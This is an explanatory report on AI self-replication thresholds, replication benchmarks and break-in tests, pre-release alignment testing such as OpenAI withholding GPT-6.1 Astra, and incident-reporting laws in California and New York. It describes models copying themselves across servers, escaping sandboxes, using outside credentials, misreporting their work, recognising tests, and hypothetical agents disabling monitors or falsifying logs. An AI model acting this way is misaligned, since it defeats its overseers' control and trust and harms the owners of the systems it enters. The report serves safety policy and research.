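*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of a self-replicating machine to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s whether one was possible. Self-replication became a proposed limit on AI in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that brings together Chinese and Western experts. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed a statement there, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The statement set out five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks, and deception.

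IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* says that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*. The statement warns that risks from misuse and loss of control could increase greatly as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence, and it takes the scientific and governmental cooperation of the Cold War as its model.

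The words "be able to" make this a capability threshold, but the condition about approval is hard to apply to an ability. A researcher who tells a model to copy itself has approved the copying, so on a strict reading no such experiment could show that a model had crossed the threshold. On a looser reading, a model that can copy itself when asked could also do so without being asked. The statement does not specify which reading is right.

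Developers had adopted similar thresholds a few months earlier. Anthropic's 2023 policy made autonomous replication a trigger for its third level of safeguards, and OpenAI's 2023 framework listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among its critical risks. Both companies later gave the ability less weight. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic reduced the trigger to a "checkpoint" in October 2024 and left it out of its capability thresholds in February 2026. In 2025, OpenAI moved replication from the categories it tracks to those it is still researching, so the ability no longer delays a release.

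A company could reasonably demote self-replication as a threshold. Copies are hard to stop only if the model can also break into computers, pay for computing power or avoid detection, and the company may prefer to set thresholds for those skills. But a model could then become able to combine those skills without triggering any duty specific to replication.

### The Fudan trials

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had already crossed the red line of self-replication. One ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, both of which anyone can download. The researchers connected each model to software that let it operate a computer, told it to replicate itself on that computer, and left it to work. They counted a trial as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running independently of the original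 at the end. The Qwen system succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the Llama system in 5 of 10.

Neither system ever refused the task, and the failures were often ordinary errors. In three trials the Llama system did not identify what a working copy would need, and in one failed run a system shut down the process running its own model.

Pan and colleagues chose open models even though OpenAI's o1 was more capable. Its weights stay on OpenAI's servers, so any "copy" an outsider could get it to make would stop working when OpenAI switched off the original. The researchers reasoned that if weaker models could replicate, the danger was already widespread.

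*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay published a few weeks later, answered "yes and no" to whether the result should cause concern, and noted gaps in the statistics. Ten trials are few. At the 95% confidence level, 5 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 76%, and 9 in 10 with about 60% to 98%. The overlap between these ranges makes it hard to rank the two systems, but it does not undermine the finding that both could do the task.

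In March 2025, a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models ten times each. This time each system had to log in to a separate environment, using credentials the researchers had supplied, and copy itself there. Eleven models succeeded at least once. Models with greater general ability succeeded more often, but one of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), small enough to run on a personal computer, and it succeeded in 3 of its 10 trials.

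The weakness of both studies is their definition of self-replication. Pan and colleagues (2025) define it as making a running, separate copy on a device the system already has access to. This covers starting the copy, but the systems needed at most a login to obtain the device, and nobody tried to find or remove the copy afterwards. The announcement that AI had crossed the red line is defensible if the line means being able to copy itself, but the evidence falls well short of showing that these systems could escape human control.

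### RepliBench and its components

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a benchmark that breaks replication into 20 families of tasks. These cover four areas: obtaining computing power and money, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on a new computer, and keeping it there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

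Air and colleagues report that the best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten tries. If the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% score requires only a 7% chance of success on each one. The measure therefore suits threats in which a model can keep trying unnoticed much better than those in which the first failed attempt alerts a bank or a cloud provider.

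The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up copies and keep them running. The Institute concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and warned that its tasks were simplified versions of the real ones.

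### Why the verdicts differ

A model's scores on the separate steps of replication do not determine its chance of completing all of them. If replication takes four independent steps and a model has a 60% chance of completing each, it completes all four about 13% of the time. If it can never complete one of the steps, it always fails, however high its average score. Nobody ran the RepliBench tasks as a single sequence, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would carry the results of one step correctly into the next. The Fudan trials did show this, but for a much shorter and easier sequence.

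The Institute and Fudan both tested whether models could set up copies of themselves on new computers. The best models of 2025 struggled with this in the Institute's tests, yet much weaker models had done it in most of their trials at Fudan. Preparation probably explains much of the gap, because the Fudan systems started with their own files in their working folder and a machine that nobody was defending. The results are compatible because models could copy themselves when people had arranged most of what they needed, but still lacked some of the skills to arrange it themselves.

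Developers' own tests produced a similar disagreement. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI tested o1 in December 2024 and o3-mini in February 2025 on replication-related tasks, and reported that the models could do only a few of the key ones. Google DeepMind had reported similar results for Gemini 1.0. Pan and colleagues argue that these tests understated what the models could do, and that the companies published too little about their set-ups for anyone to check. Weaker models succeeded in Pan and colleagues' set-up where stronger ones reportedly failed in the developers' tests, which suggests that the set-up made much of the difference. But Pan and colleagues did not run o1 or Gemini in their own set-up, so they could not show how much the set-up mattered.

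### Breaking in first

By 2026 researchers had begun to test the steps together. Air and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Palisade, required a model to find a weakness in a server, break in, install a working copy of a model there and start it. The open model Qwen3.6-27B did this with its own weights in 33% of runs. Closed models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

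Success rates rose sharply between releases. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 in 16% and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. That is the right choice for measuring ability, but it more than doubles the rate for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs and succeeded in 12, or about 15% of the total.

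The researchers also gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt and let it run. It spread to three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack, and the full chain spanned three continents. The researchers then ended the experiment.

The targets were much easier than real ones. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and the prompt told the model which server to attack. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the experiment was a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He considered criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks a more realistic worry than a model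 roaming the internet. Other experts told the outlet that moving the model's large files across a monitored network would look suspicious.

Watkins is worried about misuse, which falls outside autonomy risk. But the model needs the same ability to self-replicate whether a criminal or the model itself starts the process, so a capability threshold would cover both cases.

Air and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, as evidence that a frontier model can find and exploit real weaknesses and escape a closed-off test environment. The model did not copy its weights or replicate in that incident. So by the middle of 2026 there was evidence of skilled hacking of real software and of complete replication against easy targets, but not of a model doing both together.

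### Cheap devices

Large files and scarce hardware are less of an obstacle for small models. In an October 2026 study of such models, Zhou and Freeman linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each (about $825 in total), and ran a fairly capable model with 26 billion parameters across them. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the model produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so a 300-word answer takes about 17 minutes.

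Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and models stronger than it completed the whole process in simplified tests. In one test, GLM-5.2 reached all 8 simulated devices in 4 of 5 trials. Zhou and Freeman called this result an upper bound because the devices had no password protection, and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate.

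They estimate that such a replicator might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 10 after ten days and about 1,000 after a month. Businesses took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to 2024 figures that Air and colleagues cite. Intrusions on household devices would probably take longer to detect, since few people monitor devices such as television boxes.

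The reaction in October repeated the argument over the Fudan study. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the researchers had removed some security steps. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) denied that the experiments showed self-replication at all, partly because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

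| Test | Starting conditions | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Access to the machine provided | 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 trials | No need to obtain resources |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Login details provided | 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once | No defended target |
| RepliBench, 2025 | Separate, simplified tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 families, with ten tries | Steps never joined |
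| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Model had to break in | 33% for the best open model, 81% for the best closed one | Easy targets; closed models installed another model |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Simulated devices without passwords | GLM-5.2 reached all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials | Security removed |

### Replication as a trigger

The lead time a replication threshold gives depends on how hard the test is. A rule based on the Fudan task would have applied to open models in 2024, nearly two years before Zhou and Freeman wrote that a full rogue replicator did not yet exist. But it would also have applied to models that run on a home computer, and requiring developers to withhold all of them would have been a very heavy restriction for the safety it added.

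A harder test gives developers less warning than it seems to. If a rule had required 50% success on the task set by Air and colleagues, Opus 4.5 would have fallen far short in November 2025, and its successor would have passed easily three months later. A developer watching for the threshold would have had one release cycle to prepare. It would make more sense to begin lighter duties at a low success rate, perhaps 10%, and to treat a rise in that rate between releases as a warning.

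The duty also has to begin before release if the model is open, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A company's policy covers only its own models, so even if Anthropic restored its old threshold, it would not apply to Qwen or GLM. The Beijing red line applies to every AI system, but it binds nobody until governments enforce it.

Replication is easier to verify than the acceleration of AI research, because a tester can send a message to the separate copy and see whether it responds. Air and colleagues published their code and records of their runs, and Pan and colleagues published the design of their agent software, so other researchers can repeat their tests on open models. Outsiders can test whether a closed model can install another model, but only its developer can test whether it could take its own weights.

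However, nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test, because it would mean letting a model break into strangers' computers and try to stay there. Every safe experiment has to leave something out, such as the defences, the search for a target or the need to pay, so a developer can always argue that the missing part would have stopped the model. Only an actual escape would be conclusive evidence, and by then the threshold could no longer provide advance warning.

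A threshold defined only as the ability to replicate is very open to dispute. A better rule would specify whether the model has to copy its own weights, what access it starts with, what defences it faces and how often it must succeed. The requirement about weights alone can decide whether the threshold is met. Opus 4.6 achieved the highest success rate in the Palisade tests, but it installed a different model, so a rule about a system copying *itself* might not apply to it, even though the result would still be an unauthorised AI agent on somebody else's server.

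Having the ability to self-replicate also does not mean that a model will use it. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when they were under pressure in their work and controlled a group of computers. With evidence this mixed, success in a simplified test justifies more testing and a report to a regulator, but does not by itself justify withholding a model. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint, which prompted further tests, was close to what a rule should require, but the company dropped it in the month it released Opus 4.6.

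## Behaviour in tests as grounds for withholding a model

In most replication tests, researchers told the model to copy itself, so the results show little about what it would do unasked. Developers also run alignment tests, which measure how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did badly in them.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

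On September 28, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that it had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely.

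One area was honesty, because the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain's own statement was milder. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on how it reported its work. The Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. The improvement and the failure to stay within its authorization may be connected, because an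 agent that gives up less easily has more occasions to look for a way around whatever is blocking it.

Beaumont called the decision a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models. Both were partly right, since OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Its customers therefore waited some weeks for a successor.

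The timing is some reason for caution about the company's motives. OpenAI announced the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a week after it had paused training of its most advanced models because agents had exceeded their instructions. It had something to gain from looking strict, but it also gave up a more capable product that was nearly ready to sell.

### An observed event before release

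OpenAI acted on an observed event. Its testers saw the model overstep and misreport before any customer had used it and before it had harmed anyone outside the company.

OpenAI's treatment of the previous model shows how this differs from a capability threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on September 1. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI released it two days later. Within one month, the company released a model with the most dangerous ability it had ever rated and withheld the next one because of its behaviour.

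It is defensible to give a model's bad conduct in tests more weight than its dangerous abilities when deciding whether to withhold it. The ability to find security flaws also helps the people who repair them, and a developer can put safeguards around it. A model that misreports its work weakens some of those safeguards, because users may rely on its reports to decide whether to step in. A developer may also be able to train bad conduct out of a model without making it less capable, whereas removing a dangerous ability usually removes a useful one too.

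However, testers create the situations they observe, so a developer can dismiss a bad result as a product of an artificial set-up. California lawmakers took this objection seriously, and SB 53 does not count deception as a reportable incident when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Test results are better suited to justifying a decision to withhold a model than to showing that something dangerous has happened in the world, because withholding requires less certainty.

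OpenAI withheld the model only days or weeks before the planned launch, but that was early enough to protect customers. Withholding a model from customers does not by itself stop the developer's staff from using it. Ray (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain told reporters OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. A rule with that aim would have to apply the same test before internal use.

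### Which standard the model missed

Jain called the company's bar for safety and alignment "extremely high", but the statements reporters quoted contain no pass mark. The closest public rule is in the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. That rule probably applied to GPT-6.1, since its predecessor was already above the High threshold for cybersecurity. A tendency to exceed authorization would be a good reason to conclude that the risks remained too large. But the framework bases its thresholds on what a model can do and sets no rate of exceeding authorization or misreporting at which OpenAI must withhold a model.

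The specific standard was therefore internal, which makes it hard for outsiders to enforce. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project could at least cite a published table. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 despite the test results, a watchdog would have had neither the results nor a pass mark to compare them with. OpenAI can also lower the standard without outsiders noticing.

OpenAI has published more about its practices since then, beginning on the day the shelving became public. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It was still working on a framework to codify this. The proposal covers training, so it would not settle whether a finished model is fit for release.

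OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, comes closer. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and puts alignment testing and close monitoring in the second stage. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains research-stage models in an environment without internet access, automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

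OpenAI also wrote in the November post that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Outsiders can see a delay, but it doesn't show them which behaviour caused it or how often that behaviour occurred. A public standard would have to name the tests and the acceptable rate. Some of the groundwork exists. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, describes the company's three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and auditing by people or systems that try to provoke bad behaviour.

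### What rate should count as an event

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, though it also overstepped in tests, if rarely. Testers placed the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, which they had deliberately weakened with gaps it could exploit. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low.

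If a single occurrence counted as an event, Anthropic would have had to withhold all three models. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to test less. A model that oversteps in 3.1% of scenarios has a 73% chance of never overstepping in 10 scenarios, but only about a 4% chance in 100. The rule makes sense only if someone other than the developer sets the number of scenarios.

A fixed ceiling, such as 5%, would separate Mythos 5 from the other two. But what the ceiling means depends on how tempting the scenarios are, and a developer could lower its model's score by strengthening the sandbox. A rate of 3.1% in test scenarios also does not imply 3.1% of ordinary sessions. If one real session in 1,000 offered a similar opportunity, and a product ran 10 million sessions a day, the model would meet 10,000 opportunities a day and take about 310 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends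 on what the credentials give access to, so a ceiling should be lower for acts that could do more damage.

Jain's explanation suggests another approach, which is to compare each model with its predecessor. GPT-6.1 regressed, and OpenAI withheld it. Mythos 5.2 did much better than Mythos 5 and would pass. But a model that overstepped in 38% of scenarios would also have counted as an improvement on Mythos 5, and a model whose rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% would have failed. This comparison therefore works better alongside a ceiling than in place of one.

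Small differences also take far more testing to detect than large ones. A tester could tell a rate of 3.1% from one of 39% with a few dozen scenarios per model. Reliably telling 3.1% from 3.3% would take roughly 120,000 scenarios per model, so the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is a poor basis for ranking them. A sensible rule would require the developer to show, at a stated confidence level, that the rate is below the ceiling. For a ceiling of 1% and 95% confidence, the model would have to complete about 300 scenarios without overstepping.

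### Models that suspect a test

All of these rules assume that a model behaves in use roughly as it does in tests. That assumption has become harder to defend because models often recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Help Net Security, the model voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

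OpenAI wrote on its alignment research blog that awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment tests, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. However, a model that considers whether it is being tested is not necessarily sure that it is, and it may behave just as well when it suspects nothing.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. A tester runs 100 scenarios, and the model suspects a test in 96 of them. It behaves well in all 96 but oversteps in 3 of the other 4. The tester records a rate of 3%, while the rate among the cases where the model suspected nothing is 75%. If suspicion made no difference, the same 3% would be an accurate estimate. The recorded rate alone cannot separate the two cases. (The two figures for Mythos 5.2 come from different tests, so nobody can combine them in this way to estimate its true rate.)

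A model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. If a model oversteps even when it may suspect it is being watched, its developer has good reason to expect the same or worse in use. The main exception is a model that oversteps because it takes the scenario for a harmless exercise. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 on bad results was therefore better supported than any decision to release a model on good ones. Anthropic's case for Mythos 5.2 needs evidence besides the 3.1%, such as monitoring of the model in real work.

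### Making tests resemble use

One remedy is to test a model on material from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an existing model, deletes that model's reply and has the new model write its own. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, the model labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests as tests.

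OpenAI registered predictions in advance of how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, and made similar predictions in retrospect for other models in the series. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, OpenAI might have predicted 15 or about 7. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. A rule based on predicted rates would therefore need a wide safety margin, but unlike with a rule based on sandbox scores, the developer could compare the prediction with what happened after release.

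The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, though a large service could still produce such behaviour many times a day. OpenAI also usually regenerates only one reply per conversation, whereas an agent may exceed its authorization over many steps. To test agents, the company replayed 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4, replacing that model with GPT-5.5 and using another model to simulate the software tools' responses, which kept the new agent away from live systems. GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

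Outside auditors lack the private conversations that make the method accurate. When OpenAI instead used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An auditor could therefore catch a developer's estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that was slightly too favourable.

### Combining motive, ability and evasion

A single bad result also doesn't show how dangerous a model is overall. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to assess this in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, a November paper from researchers in China and Britain. They argue that loss of control requires three factors together: misaligned motive (pursuing aims that people did not intend), the capability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They split these factors into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation,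 cyber skill and deception, and measured them with 29 tasks.

Huang and colleagues multiply a model's scores for motive, capability and evasion to get an overall score, so a model needs a substantial score on each to rank as dangerous. The 13 models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17 overall, which they judged to be below the level that might enable loss of control. Multiplication makes these scores look low, since a model that scored 0.55 on all three factors would get only about 0.17 overall.

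To see whether the score predicted failures, they built 20 risk scenarios with 20 cases each. A model failed a case if it completed the harmful objective and a monitoring model did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the average failure rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual scenarios the correlation fell to 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation in failures.

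Capability alone did not explain the results, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite performing similarly on the capability measures. This supports OpenAI's decision to treat conduct separately from ability. The models were generally good at recognising the context they were in, averaging 0.71 on that aspect, but were much less inclined to act against oversight.

The scores are more useful for choosing which models to examine closely than for deciding which to withhold. Huang and colleagues predicted behaviour in simulations from behaviour in other tests, so they did not establish that the score predicts behaviour in use. Some of their scenarios included instructions that pushed the agent towards the harmful act, so a failure there may reflect obedience as much as the model's own motive. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, its motive score will be too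 low, and the final score will be too low by the same proportion because the motive score is multiplied into it.

The framework does help a developer decide what to do after a model fails. Huang and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the motives for which it had scored worst. Its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, while its average on general ability tests fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. When they also told the monitoring model which weaknesses to look for, the failure rate fell to 22%, which is a real improvement but still more than one case in five. A developer that had not set its pass mark beforehand could present such a result as a reason to release the model. Retraining a model on the same tests used to judge it might also improve its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

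## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: from near misses to injury

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standard, whereas American states have tried to define in law which events a developer must report to the government. The earliest of these texts covered near misses, including a model doing something nobody had asked for. The laws that followed mostly require a report only after someone has been killed or injured.

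### SB 1047 and the reportable near miss

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in August 2024. It applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing power. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable gravity.

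A developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if no critical harm had occurred. An incident could qualify if the model acted on its own without a user's request, its weights leaked or unauthorised people obtained them, its controls failed critically, or someone used it without authorisation to cause critical harm.

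The hypothetical agent that switched off a monitor overnight would have met the first of these conditions, since nobody asked it to. The developer would still have had to determine whether the act demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. It probably did not if the server was doing routine maintenance, but it might well have if the server controlled part of a power grid. The trigger therefore required a demonstrable increase in risk, but not actual damage.

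The penalties depended more on harm. The bill reserved its largest fines for violations that caused death, injury or property loss, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, these fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. A developer that concealed a harmless near miss would probably have avoided such a fine, though the Attorney General could still have sought a court order.

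SB 1047 also contained a rule based on capability. Before releasing a model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not use or release the model this way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its June 2024 bill analysis *SB 1047*, called basic risk assessments and a ban in extreme cases the least Californians should expect from the industry.

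Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill regulated the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. These objections concern which models the law should cover, not which incidents developers should report. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

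### New York's first trigger and its replacement

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, also used a near-miss trigger. It required a large developer to report each "safety incident" within 72 hours. Its list of incidents was close to California's and included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

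New York's RAISE Act was worded to cover near misses better than California's SB 1047. SB 1047 required an incident to increase the risk of critical harm, while the RAISE Act required only that it give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox, does nothing harmful, and lets the staff shut it down an hour later. The escape may not have made the world more dangerous, but it is evidence that the sandbox was weaker than its builders thought, which New York's wording covers more clearly than California's did.

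Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". By then California had passed a narrower law, SB 53, and Hochul wanted the two states' laws to match. When she signed the act, she and the legislature's leaders had already agreed to lower its penalties and to use a revenue test to determine which developers it would cover, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

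The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed on March 27, repealed the original article and adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. It also moved the law's effective date to January 1, 2027. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force from March 19, so New York had a near-miss trigger on paper for eight days.

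Besides removing the trigger, the amendment dropped the first text's ban on deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

### The four incidents in SB 53

SB 53 took effect in California on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The definition changed a good deal in the bill's last weeks. An earlier analysis from the same committee, also titled *SB 53* (2025), records the July text, and Counsel Stack reproduces the text now in force.

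| Kind of incident | July 2025 text | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or removing them without permission | No harm needed | Must result in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm: "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm needed | Harm needed |
| Loss of control of a model | Must cause death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Must cause death or bodily injury |
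| Deception of the developer by the model | No harm or increased risk needed | No harm needed, but must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July version of the bill would have required developers to report weight theft or deception even if no harm had resulted. In the September version, only deception was still reportable without harm, and only under a new condition. According to the committee's September analysis, amendments narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, in part by limiting some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress had opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed it unless amended.

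The requirement of death or bodily injury is new for weight theft. For loss of control, the July text already required harm, and the amendment removed damage to money and property from the harms that counted, although *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary by a supporter of the bill, describes the requirement as new for both. If the act of the invented agent that silenced an alarm at a payments firm counted as loss of control, the firm's $30 million loss would have made it reportable under the July text. Under the law in force it is not reportable, because nobody was hurt and the loss is far below the $1 billion that would make it catastrophic.

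The added words make the biggest difference for weight theft. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, its developer cannot switch the copy off or see how it is used. A warning would help most at the time of the theft, which is also a fairly clear event. SB 53 does not require a warning until the theft "results in" an injury, and the developer may have no way of knowing that it has. For example, a hospital hit by a cyberattack is unlikely to know whose model the attackers used.

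The law's list of definitions does not include "loss of control," and Stix and colleagues found in their review of the research that people use the phrase in many ways. If a warehouse agent ignores one command to stop and a worker breaks a leg, a strict reader would call it a malfunction, while a looser one would call it loss of control that caused bodily injury.

### Deception, the one trigger that needs no injury

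The deception clause is the only part of the definition that an observed event can meet without causing harm. An incident must satisfy all four of the clause's elements.

First, the model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". A model that lies to a customer, or tricks another company's server into letting it in, has not deceived its developer. Simple disobedience may not count either. The agent that switched off a monitor overnight told no lies and did not hide what it had done, so its developer could argue that it broke a rule without deceiving anyone. That argument would be much harder to make if the agent had also edited the log to make the monitor look active.

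The deception must also serve "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has set up. A model that exaggerates how well it finished a task misleads its developer but may not undermine any control. It is unclear whether a failed attempt counts. "To subvert" most naturally describes an aim, which would include a lie that staff detected immediately, but a developer could read it as requiring success.

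The event must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but developers run many other kinds of test. Suppose staff are testing how well a model finds software flaws, and the model falsifies its activity record to reach a machine outside the exercise. The staff designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception does not apply on its plain wording. A developer might reply that any security test invites a model to get round controls.

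Finally, the model must act "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest element to establish. A catastrophic risk is by definition already a foreseeable and material risk of a very large disaster, so the developer must judge whether one act of deception shows a material increase in that risk. The law provides no baseline, so informed people could agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether the risk had materially increased.

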